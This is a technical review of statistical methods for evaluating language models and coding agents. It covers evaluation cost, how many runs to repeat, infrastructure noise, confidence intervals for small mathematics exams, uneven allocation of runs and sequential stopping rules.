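Price is also a poor guide to how well an agent will do. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2% on the same leaderboard, but Astra cost $3,300 and Sol cost $600. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues compared two setups that scored within two points of each other, although one cost $171 and the other $1,577. In such cases, a buyer may not need to know which agent is slightly better. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) treats the choice of a coding agent as a decision under a fixed testing budget rather than a ranking problem. It warns that inconsistent cost records can distort the comparison.

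### Spending less on each comparison

Tasks that every agent solves, or that none solves, barely help an evaluator judge which agent is better. Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% across the benchmarks that had enough such tasks. In the hardest test, where the agents used scaffolds that were not in the data used to select the tasks, the best selection method ranked about 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full benchmark.

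The total-runs formula shows how this kind of selection can save money when random subsets do not. Suppose two agents get identical results on half the tasks every time. Dropping those tasks doubles both W and the gap, which halves W/gap² and therefore the number of runs needed. But the score on the selected tasks no longer estimates the score on the full benchmark, and Ndzomga found that predicted scores became much less accurate when the scaffold changed. The full rankings used as the standard were also noisy, because most of the benchmarks had only one run per task.

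Stopping runs early also saves money. *EarlyEval* predicts from a partly finished run whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough. On three agent benchmarks, this substantially reduced steps and tokens while keeping scores and rankings close to the originals. Reusing stored runs can save money too. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now number their releases to show whether a change requires new runs or only regrading old ones. If only the tests have changed, an evaluator can apply them to the stored results without paying to run the agents again.

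### Who repeats agent runs

Evaluators differ widely in how often they repeat agent tasks. Kapoor and colleagues used single runs for most of their leaderboard because of the cost, and they acknowledge that this left them without statistical validation. They also dropped a planned test of Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark after estimating that it would cost about $20,000. Anthropic's default spending limit was also an obstacle, at $5,000 a month even for its highest tier of customers.

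The official instructions for the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard call for five runs of each of its 89 tasks. The leaderboard's 17 entries cost between $134 and $2,059 each. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, the leaderboard scores are generally averages over several runs of the whole set. Artificial Analysis varies the number of runs by benchmark.

| Evaluator and benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task |
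|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, official leaderboard | 89 | 5 |
| Artificial Analysis, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis, FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source code) | 132 | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis, AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 91 | 1 |
| Artificial Analysis, AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 657 | 1 |
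| Artificial Analysis, EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA (company workflows) | 1,117 | 3 |

Benchmarks with fewer tasks don't always get more runs per task. A single run is easiest to defend for AutomationBench-AA, because averaging over 657 tasks removes much of the randomness. It is harder to defend for AA-Briefcase, which has only 91 tasks and counts for 15% of the company's main index. However, AA-Briefcase is graded by criteria and head-to-head comparisons, which are less crude than a pass or fail.

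Three runs per task are not enough to separate the leaders on a small benchmark. On Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. With 66 tasks and three runs of each, these scores correspond to 133, 129 and 127 successes out of 198. If W is 0.1, randomness between runs alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3.1-point gap between first and third place. Five runs per task would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points.

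Readers also need to know which errors a published margin includes. Snorkel AI says the margins on its page, such as 64.8% plus or minus 3.1 for Opus 5.5, reflect variation between runs, so they apply to the score on its fixed set of 66 tasks. As an estimate for command-line tasks in general, that score has a standard error of roughly 4 to 5 points, even after five runs of each task.

Single runs can also mislead researchers who look for patterns across many agents. Kapoor and colleagues report that higher reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, which they present as surprising. But if effort made no difference, we would expect at least 18 such failures by chance, because ties count as failures to improve. On 50 tasks with a W of 0.11, the difference between two single passes has a standard error of about 6.6 points from run-to-run variation alone. The result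 is consistent with no effect, or with a modest improvement that the single runs were too noisy to show.

### Errors that every run shares

Repetition only removes errors that vary from run to run. If an agent's computer has too little memory for a task, every run of that task may fail, and the average will settle on the wrong value.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* directly measures this effect. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Their system guaranteed each task its recommended memory but stopped the task as soon as it used more, so a brief spike could end a run that was otherwise going well. The leaderboard used a more lenient system. The engineers then ran the same Claude model under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

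Removing the resource limit raised the score by 6 points. Raising it to three times the recommended resources mainly reduced crashes. The share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so rescued runs can't explain the whole increase. Agents with more memory could also use methods that were impossible with less. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, and a small machine runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The limit can therefore change which of two models scores higher, even when both run under the same one.

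The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. With 227 problems and ten runs of each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. That is only about 1.6 standard errors if W was 0.1, or 2.1 if it was 0.06, so the size of the effect is uncertain. However, the score rose with each increase in memory.

Suppose the 1.54-point gap is real, and two equally good agents are run on SWE-bench Verified on machines that differ in this way. With one run per task, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, and an evaluator would probably dismiss the gap as noise. With 36 runs per task, the standard error is 0.35 points, and the same gap is more than four standard errors. The extra 35,000 agent runs would make a difference between the machines look like strong evidence of a difference between the agents.

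Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, memory and processor limits. They gave every task eight hours, a limit they report frontier models now rarely or never reach. Anthropic has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but has not measured the effect. Repetition can help with this variation if the evaluator spreads the runs over several days, since thirty-six runs launched on the same afternoon would share the same traffic.

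The scaffold can affect the score far more than the machine does. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a difference of almost 29 points, or about 19 times the standard deviation of a typical pass. Bjarnason and colleagues kept each scaffold's default settings, which allowed up to 500 tool calls per run in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym. They don't establish how much of the score difference comes from these limits. Ten runs per task give a precise score for each pairing of model and scaffold, but not a single score for Devstral-2 itself.

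Missing and faulty tasks also affect every run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If a task's tests reject a correct solution, they will generally reject it on every run.

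Reading transcripts can reveal faults that repeated runs would not. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their transcripts and found that one scaffold for an airline customer-service benchmark had given agents examples from the test. They discarded the affected runs, which had cost about $1,000. Running every task a second time would have cost another $1,000 and reproduced the inflated scores.

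## Thirty-problem mathematics exams and uneven allocation of runs

Runs on small mathematics exams are cheaper than runs on agent benchmarks, but the questions are scarce. The most widely used of these exams is AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition run by the Mathematical Association of America. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, AIME has two exams a year with 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can therefore mark the answers by exact match. But an evaluator who wants more than 30 problems has to wait for the next exam or use old ones that models may have seen in training.

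Generating more answers to the same problems takes only computing time, and not much of it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, generated 8.7 million answers to mathematics, science and programming questions in about 411 hours of jobs on machines with eight graphics processors each, or about 0.17 seconds of machine time per answer. By comparison, one of Bjarnason and colleagues' agent runs took about five minutes of processor time.

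AIME is now too easy for the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena, a public platform for testing models on mathematics, retired its competition benchmarks because scores were high and the problems may have leaked into training data. Researchers who develop training methods on smaller models still use AIME heavily.

### How many runs evaluators use

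In recent papers on training methods, researchers usually run each AIME problem between 8 and 32 times. *Fork Preference Distillation* (2026) and *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) use 32 runs. *Janus-MOPD* (2026) and *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) use 16, *Shuffled OPSD* (2026) and *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) use 12, and *Residual Advantage* (2026) uses 8. DeepSeek used 64 runs per problem for the small models it released with R1 in 2025.

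Some of these papers run larger benchmarks only once, as *Fork Preference Distillation* does for MATH500. This makes sense under the fixed-set target because the paper collects 960 answers on each AIME exam and 500 on MATH500, so the scores have roughly similar errors if W is similar. However, the researchers trained each version of their model only once, so the scores leave out variation between training runs.

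Repeating every benchmark equally wastes runs on the large ones. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) ran every benchmark eight times and reports standard deviations below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on GPQA and below 0.5 on the rest. For the rest, the seven extra runs reduced the error by at most about 0.3 points. *Jais 3* (2026) ran every benchmark three times, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The most variable benchmark, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, had only 100 questions.

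### Twenty seeds on AIME 2024

A random seed is the number that starts a model's random draws, so a new seed gives a new run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open models with 20 seeds each on AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, an easier competition with 40 problems. On AIME, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

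They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs, because a standard deviation can't be that large if the runs are independent. W is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation of one run on 30 problems is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In their table of results for a larger group of models, with ten seeds each, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 range from 0 to 8.9 points.

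Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on exams this small, because the average scores they measured became much more stable by then. Ten runs is still low for comparing similar models. With a standard deviation of 5 points, typical of the DeepSeek-derived models they tested, ten runs of each model are enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points. Detecting a two-point gap takes about 98 runs per problem, by the formula used for coding agents, K = 15.7 × (σ/gap)².

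Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce many published gains. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks for models trained from a small DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct answers), but the retest found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues also plot the gains of such models against the spread of the original model's single runs, which is too strict a comparison for ten-run averages. DeepScaleR, trained from the same DeepSeek model, scored 8.3 points higher than that model on AIME 2024. This gain is less than two standard deviations of a single run, but about 3.2 standard errors of the difference between the averages.

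More runs on the same exam can make a misleading result look more certain, while a new exam can expose the problem. LIMR, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for the original. With ten runs each, the gap is more than six standard errors. On AIME 2025, however, LIMR scored 7.8% and the original 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this pattern as a sign of overfitting to the older exam, although the training did help elsewhere, with a gain of 12 points on MATH500.

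Scores also seemed to depend on hardware. When the researchers ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. If these were ten-run averages, as in most of the study, chance would produce a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst of five clusters. The 8-point gap therefore suggests a real effect, but the 6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

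### An interval of 1.85 points or 14

Shen and colleagues report that for Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, on AIME 2024, the 95% interval for the fixed-set target is still 1.85 points either side of the score after 32 runs per problem. Halving that margin would take four times as many runs, or 128 per problem.

This interval implies a standard error of 0.94 points and a W of 30 × 32 × 0.0094², or about 0.086. The interval for the population target also requires B, which depends on the average score. Ten of the 30 problems had a success probability below 0.2 and eleven had one above 0.8, so the average is between 35% and 67%. For any average m in that range, m(1-m) is between 0.22 and 0.25. Subtracting W gives a B of 0.13 to 0.16, so the interval for the population target extends 13 to 15 points either side of the average. The table uses a B of 0.15.

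| Runs per problem | Answers | 95% interval, fixed-set target | 95% interval, population target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | ± 10.5 points | ± 17.4 points |
| 4 | 120 | ± 5.2 | ± 14.8 |
| 8 | 240 | ± 3.7 | ± 14.3 |
| 16 | 480 | ± 2.6 | ± 14.1 |
| 32 | 960 | ± 1.85 | ± 14.0 |
| 128 | 3,840 | ± 0.9 | ± 13.9 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0 | ± 13.9 |

Runs beyond the fourth add almost nothing to an estimate of how well this model handles AIME-style problems in general, but every increase in runs shown in the table helps a developer check whether a new version does better on these 30 problems.

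*MathArena* (2025) used four runs per problem. To check that this was enough, it sampled 100 solutions per problem from several models and split them into 25 four-run estimates, which were close together. But all 25 estimates used the same problems, so the check covers only a model's expected score on that fixed set.

Pooling exams from several years gives a much narrower population interval for a similar number of answers. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) combines nine AIME exams from 2022 to 2026 into a set of 135 problems. If W and B were the same as above, seven runs of this set would take 945 answers and give a population interval of about ±6.8 points, half the width from 32 runs of one thirty-problem exam.

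Contamination reduces the number of usable problems. In that paper, 53 of the 135 problems also appeared in a training dataset and two in the validation data, which left 80. Only six of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023 remained. Twelve runs on each of the 80 would give an interval of about ±8.7 points, still far narrower than ±14.

New mathematics questions can also be inexpensive. MathArena now creates questions every month from recent research papers. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, an edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes a day of human review. The August 2026 edition had 57 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol costs an average of $1.07 per problem on MathArena, so the model calls to create an edition of that size cost less than running GPT-6.1 Sol on it twice. The day of review adds to the cost, but each edition is used to test many models.

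### Intervals for 15 or 30 questions

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which makes the average of many independent results approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this approximation can be poor when there are few questions. In the paper, 80,000 benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions were simulated with one run per question. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from resampling the questions also contained it less often than intended.

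The problem arises because the standard error is estimated from the score itself. When luck pushes a model's score close to 100%, it also shrinks the standard error and so narrows the interval. A model that answers all 15 questions of one AIME paper correctly gets a standard error of zero and an interval of exactly 100%, even though a model with a 90% chance on every question would get a perfect score about 21% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals like this, and others that extended above 100%, in real results from the second AIME paper of 2025.

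They recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It includes every possible true score that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score s, with the standard error calculated from that true score. Solving for the endpoints, with z = 1.96, gives

**[s + z²/(2N) ± z√(s(1-s)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)**

A Bayesian interval works about as well. It assumes that every true score from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. After S correct answers and F wrong ones, the true score then has a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

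| Correct answers out of 15 | Normal approximation | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28% to 79% | 30% to 75% | 30% to 75% |
| 14 | 81% to 106% | 70% to 99% | 70% to 98% |
| 15 | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% | 79% to 100% |

These intervals are for the population target with one run per question. Repeated runs don't make the normal approximation safe for that target, because 32 runs of 30 problems still cover only 30 problems. A simple adjustment is to replace 1.96 with 2.045, the value from Student's t-distribution for 30 questions, which widens the 14.0 points above to 14.6. Bowyer and colleagues also give a Bayesian model for groups of related questions, in which each group has its own success probability. The model also suits repeated runs if we treat each question as a group and its runs as the members. In their simulations, the model's intervals had close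 to the right coverage even with few questions, while those from the standard correction for grouped questions did not.

For the fixed-set target, 960 answers are usually enough for the normal approximation, unless the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual interval works for large benchmarks, but decline to say how many questions a benchmark needs before the interval is safe to use. They argue on practical grounds that the alternatives take no extra effort and do no worse on large benchmarks. Wilson intervals take one line of code in a standard statistics package, so there seems to be little reason not to use them for single runs.

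### Giving noisy questions more runs

So far, every question has had the same number of runs, which is inefficient under the fixed-set target. A question with p = 0.5 has a variance of 0.25 per run, while a question with p = 0.99 has a variance of about 0.01 and needs few runs.

If question i gets Kᵢ runs, the variance of the score is the sum of pᵢ(1-pᵢ)/Kᵢ over all N questions, divided by N². One more run on a question reduces its term by pᵢ(1-pᵢ)/[Kᵢ(Kᵢ + 1)], or roughly pᵢ(1-pᵢ)/Kᵢ². At the best allocation, this reduction is the same for every question, since otherwise moving a run from one question to another would help. The best Kᵢ is therefore proportional to the square root of pᵢ(1-pᵢ), a rule statisticians call Neyman allocation.

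Suppose 18 runs are divided among three questions whose single-run scores have standard deviations of 0.5, 0.3 and about 0.1. The runs should be in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1, so the questions get 10, 6 and 2 runs.

| Success probability (p) | p(1-p) | Equal runs | Contribution | Best runs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.0417 | 10 | 0.0250 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 6 | 0.0150 | 6 | 0.0150 |
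| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 6 | 0.0017 | 2 | 0.0050 |
| Total | | 18 | 0.0583 | 18 | 0.0450 |

The variance falls by 23%, and the standard error falls from 8.0 points to 7.1. Equal allocation would need 23 or 24 runs instead of 18 to match this. Making the runs proportional to p(1-p) itself would give 13, 4 and 1, which is too uneven and cuts the variance by only 11%.

The evaluator has to average each question's runs first, then average the three results. Averaging all 18 marks together would give the first question more than half the weight and change what the score measures.

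### Learning which questions are noisy

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know p beforehand and has to use some of the runs to estimate it. Shen and colleagues divide the work into four steps.

1. Run every question the same small number of times. For a 30-question exam with a budget of 32 runs per question, this pilot takes ten.
2. Estimate p(1-p) for each question from its own pilot results and those of the other questions. The method assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution and uses the whole pilot to estimate its mean and spread.
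3. Give every question one further run, then assign the remaining runs one at a time to whichever question offers the largest estimated reduction in variance.
4. Calculate one score from the pilot and another from the later runs, then combine them with weights fixed in advance. In this example, the pilot gets a weight of 0.29.

The second step keeps a question from getting too few further runs because its first results happened to be identical. A question with p = 0.9 has about a 35% chance of ten correct answers in ten runs. The variance estimated from those runs alone would be zero, and the question would get only one further run. The method's estimate is never zero. It is small if most other questions were always right or always wrong in their runs, and larger if many had a mix of right and wrong answers.

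The last step combines the two scores using fixed weights. Each score is unbiased, so the combination is too. Averaging all of a question's answers together would introduce bias, because a lucky streak in the pilot reduces the number of later runs that could correct it.

### The test on 8.7 million answers

Shen and colleagues collected 1,024 answers to each of 1,418 questions from six Qwen models. The questions formed 18 groups, including three years of AIME, giving 108 model-group pairs. They dropped one pair in which the answers to each question were either all right or all wrong. For the other 107, they treated the measured success probabilities as the true ones and simulated the method thousands of times.

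| Average runs per question | Variance relative to equal runs | Equal runs needed for the same precision | Relative variance if every p were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.2% | 9 | 40.7% |
| 16 | 80.1% | 20 | 39.9% |
| 32 | 73.0% | 44 | 39.5% |
| 64 | 66.4% | 96 | 39.3% |

The variance falls by 12.8% with 8 runs per question and by 33.6% with 64. Interval widths fall by less, about 7% and 19%. If every p were known, allocation could cut the variance by about 60% at any of these budgets, so even with 64 runs the method achieves little more than half the possible reduction. The pilot uses runs on questions that don't need them, and its estimates are rough. Pooling across questions made little difference. A version that estimated each question separately, but never as exactly zero, cut the variance by 10.4% to 33.0%. A version that used the raw pilot results, including zeros, cut it by at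 most 8.5%. The researchers tuned both versions on the test data, which gave them an advantage over the full method.

On AIME 2024 with Qwen3.5-4B, the method did worse than average. With 32 runs per problem, it reduced the variance by 16% and narrowed the interval from 1.85 points to 1.70. The population interval would stay at 14.0 points.

Uneven allocation increased the variance in only one of the 107 cases, a set of 100 mathematics problems with the same model. The increase was 2.4% with 16 runs and 0.4% with 32. Of the 100 problems, 96 had a success probability p below 0.2 or above 0.8. A few pilot runs can't reliably distinguish p = 0.99 from p = 0.9, so the method moved runs to the wrong problems. The increase is small enough to ignore, but it occurred on a plausible benchmark, where knowing every p would have reduced the variance by about 23%.

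### Waiting for the pilot

When every problem gets the same number of runs, a computer can work on all the answers at once. With uneven allocation, the remaining runs can't be assigned until the slowest pilot answer is finished, so processors sit idle. Shen and colleagues reduce the wait by starting some later runs early, based on the pilot results so far. When the pilot ends, they keep the runs that the final allocation calls for and discard the rest.

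Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers were more often wrong, so keeping whichever runs finish first would probably inflate the score. Shen and colleagues therefore number the runs in advance and wait for the required ones.

The next table shows the extra time compared with equal runs at the original budget. The last column shows the extra time needed to match the precision of uneven allocation using equal runs, with the number of runs per question rounded down to a whole number.

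| Average runs per question | Uneven, waiting for the pilot | Uneven, starting early | Equal runs, similar precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 11% | 4% |
| 16 | 16% | 3% | 14% |
| 32 | 13% | 5% | 28% |
| 64 | 11% | 7% | 43% |

With 8 runs per question, adding another run is faster than allocating runs unevenly. With 16 or more, uneven allocation with an early start is faster, and with 64 it takes about a quarter less time for similar precision. These times come from one measurement per setting on one kind of machine and exclude grading.

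An evaluator who pays by the token and is in no hurry can wait for the pilot to finish and avoid paying for discarded answers. With 8 runs per question, uneven allocation used about 2% more computation than equal allocation, because the noisier questions tended to have longer answers. Equal allocation would need about 15% more runs to reach the same precision.

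## Repeating a quarter of the tasks on LiveCodeBench to obtain a confidence interval

Extra runs can make a score more accurate, as in uneven allocation, but they can also show how accurate a score already is. An evaluator may need to repeat only some of the tasks for this second purpose. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They used recorded results from 16 model setups, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with five runs on each of 880 tasks.

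Their target is the average of those 4,400 pass-or-fail results, and their main budget is 1,100 results per setup. The evaluator sees one randomly chosen run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks. This target is narrower than the fixed-set target because it covers five particular runs of each task, not the model's expected score. It suits someone who planned five runs of each task and wants to estimate their average from a quarter of the results.

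### An exact score with a wide interval

If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact average. But an evaluator who has run each task only once can't know that the other four runs would agree.

Consider two benchmarks, each with 880 tasks. On the first, each task had a 40% chance of being one the model always passes, and the model always fails the rest. On the second, the model passes every task in exactly two of its five runs. Picking one run per task at random produces the same kind of data on both: 880 independent results, each with a 40% chance of a pass. If 370 of them are passes, or 42%, the true average is 42% on the first benchmark and 40% on the second, so a reliable interval has to include both numbers. The share of passes has a standard deviation of 1.65 points, so gaps of this size are common.

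Cheng and colleagues use this argument to derive a lower limit on the interval's width. With 880 tasks and one run of each, any interval with guaranteed 95% coverage must be at least about 1 point wide on average on some benchmark where the score is exactly right. Practical intervals are much wider. Without repeats, they use Hoeffding's bound, which gives 4.6 points either side of the score and assumes only that the results are independent and lie between 0 and 1.

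### From disagreements to an error bound

Let K be the number of planned runs per task, and let p now be the share of a task's planned runs that pass. Two different runs of that task disagree with probability 2Kp(1-p)/(K-1). Write q for the average of this probability over all N tasks. A score from one run per task has a variance equal to the average of p(1-p), divided by N, so

**variance = (K - 1)q/(2KN)**

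With five planned runs, the variance is 0.4q/N, so an upper limit on the disagreement rate q gives an upper limit on the variance. The paper's simplest interval, called Audit, uses this relationship in four steps.

1. Count the disagreements among the t repeated tasks.
2. Find the largest expected number of disagreements that is still reasonably compatible with this count.
3. Divide that number by t and use the result as q in the variance formula.
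4. Convert the variance into an interval with Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using its variance and the largest error that any one task could contribute.

The 5% chance of error is split equally between steps 2 and 4. The table applies the method to 880 tasks with 220 repeats.

| Disagreements among 220 pairs | Upper limit on the expected number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
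| 0 | 3.7 | ± 1.0 points |
| 11 | 22.6 | ± 2.2 |
| 22 | 37.3 | ± 2.7 |
| 44 | 64.6 | ± 3.6 |

By comparison, drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 results uniformly at random gives an interval of about ±2.6 points for a score near 50%. Audit's interval is narrower than that only if fewer than about 18 of the 220 pairs disagree. For their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues use Joint, a tighter interval that bounds the score's error and the disagreement count together instead of one after the other.

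### How fast the interval narrows

If every pair agrees, the upper limit on q is about 3.7/t. The limit on the variance is then proportional to 1/(Nt), and the width of the interval to its square root. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rate when all runs agree and the evaluator covers every task:

**width ∝ 1/√(N(t + 1))**

Apart from constant factors, no method can guarantee a better rate, even one that chooses each run after seeing the earlier results. With no repeats, the width shrinks as 1/√N. If the evaluator repeats a fixed share of the tasks, t grows in proportion to N and the width shrinks as 1/N. Going from 880 tasks to 3,520 would narrow the interval from ±4.6 points to ±2.3 without repeats, but from ±1.0 to ±0.24 if the evaluator repeats a quarter of the tasks and finds no disagreements.

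The interval width doesn't keep shrinking at this faster rate on real benchmarks. If a constant share of pairs disagree, the variance of the score is still 0.4q/N, so the width shrinks as 1/√N again. In the median LiveCodeBench setup, all five results matched on 89% of tasks, so repeats narrow the interval by a roughly constant factor.

An evaluator who can't add runs could skip a few tasks and use those runs to repeat others. Skipping more tasks allows more repeats, which give more information about disagreements, but it also leaves more scores unknown. It is best to skip about √N tasks. The rate then becomes 1/√(N(t + √N)), which for t = 0 is N^(-3/4) instead of N^(-1/2).

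For 880 tasks, this means skipping 29 and repeating 29 others. On LiveCodeBench, the interval was 1.35 times as wide as the one from uniform sampling, compared with 1.56 times when every task was run once. With only eight extra runs, covering every task gave a narrower interval than skipping some (1.11 times as wide as the one from uniform sampling, compared with 1.33).

### What the repeats bought

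Cheng and colleagues replayed each design 1,000 times per setup. The table compares Joint, which covers every task, with uniform sampling of the same number of results.

| Tasks repeated | Total results | Median width relative to uniform sampling | Setups with a narrower interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | 1.56 | 0 of 16 |
| 15 | 895 | 0.97 | 9 |
| 88 | 968 | 0.81 | 14 |
| 220 | 1,100 | 0.69 | 15 |
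| 440 | 1,320 | 0.67 | 14 |
| 880 | 1,760 | 0.68 | 14 |

With 220 repeats, Joint gave narrower confidence intervals than uniform sampling in 15 of 16 setups, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. To reach an average width of 4 points, Joint required a median of 1,100 results, compared with 1,760 for uniform sampling.

Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, though, because a random 1,100 of the 4,400 results leaves out about 24% of the tasks, which few evaluators would choose to do. Covering every task is the main reason that the score's mean squared error was 87% lower in the median setup. A better test of the disagreement count is to compare intervals calculated with and without it from the same sampled results. Including the count made the median interval 57.5% narrower.

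Joint's guarantee also makes its intervals wider than they usually need to be, because it must hold for every possible pattern of results. At this budget, the intervals contained the target in at least 99.8% of replays for every setup, when 95% would have been enough. If 11 of the 220 pairs disagree, which is roughly what the median setup would produce, the score's standard error is about 0.4 points. An ordinary interval based on the estimated variance would then be about ±0.9 points, less than half the width of Audit's ±2.2. The ordinary interval fails when no pairs disagree, because its width is zero. With a dozen or more disagreements, it seems a reasonable choice for anyone who doesn't need a strict guarantee.

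Neither interval includes the error from planning only five runs. At the same disagreement rate, this error would add a standard error of about 0.24 points under the fixed-set target. The paper's guaranteed allowance for it is much larger, about ±2 points. Under the population target, the choice of tasks matters far more. If B is 0.2, the interval for coding tasks in general is about ±3 points, however many runs the evaluator repeats.

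### When uniform sampling gives a narrower interval

At 1,100 results, Joint gave a wider interval only on DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, by 5%. That setup also had the smallest reduction in mean squared error, which suggests that its runs disagreed unusually often for its score. Cheng and colleagues give a threshold for the disagreement rate below which Joint's interval is guaranteed to be at least as narrow on average. The threshold depends on the full score, so an evaluator can't check it in advance without outside information.

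Joint did badly on agents. When the researchers replayed the SWE-bench Verified records of Bjarnason and colleagues, counting up to two agent runs as one observation, its interval was narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons. A likely reason is that two single runs disagree on about 22% of tasks, given the W of about 0.11 estimated earlier for those agents. That is well above the rate at which Audit stops being worthwhile on LiveCodeBench.

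Small benchmarks are also a problem, even when all runs agree. In calculations with about 10% of tasks repeated, Audit's interval was 31% wider than uniform sampling's for a benchmark of 128 tasks but 34% narrower for one of 512.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Cheng and colleagues choose all the runs before seeing any results. An evaluator could instead keep adding runs and stop when the interval is narrow enough, or when it shows which of two models is better, but ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this repeated checking. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the value it estimates when the number of runs is fixed in advance, and each further check adds another chance to miss. For a normally distributed average checked at equal intervals, the chance of at least one miss is about 14% with five checks and 19% with ten.

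Someone who stops at the first significant difference will report the first of these misses. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) studies this problem in online tests of rival web page designs and reports that continuous checking can more than double the false positive rate within 10,000 observations. A false positive is certain if the checks never end.

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough usually does less harm. If the width depended only on the number of runs, the evaluator would know the stopping point beforehand, and an ordinary interval would be fine. But the width also depends on the estimated variance, so the evaluator tends to stop when that estimate is too low by chance. In the extreme case, every result so far is a pass and the ordinary interval has zero width, as can happen on a small mathematics exam.

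Always-valid intervals solve the problem. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define them as a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the target. The evaluator can therefore stop at any point, for any reason.

One way to build the interval is to test each possible score with a series of bets, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) do for benchmarks in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. To test a score of 50%, for example, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true score is higher. Each pass multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 and each failure halves it. If the true score is 50%, the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight passes in a row would bring the total to $25.63, so the evaluator could rule out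 50%. An ordinary one-sided test with a fixed number of runs would need only five passes in a row. The interval consists of all the scores the evaluator has not yet ruled out.

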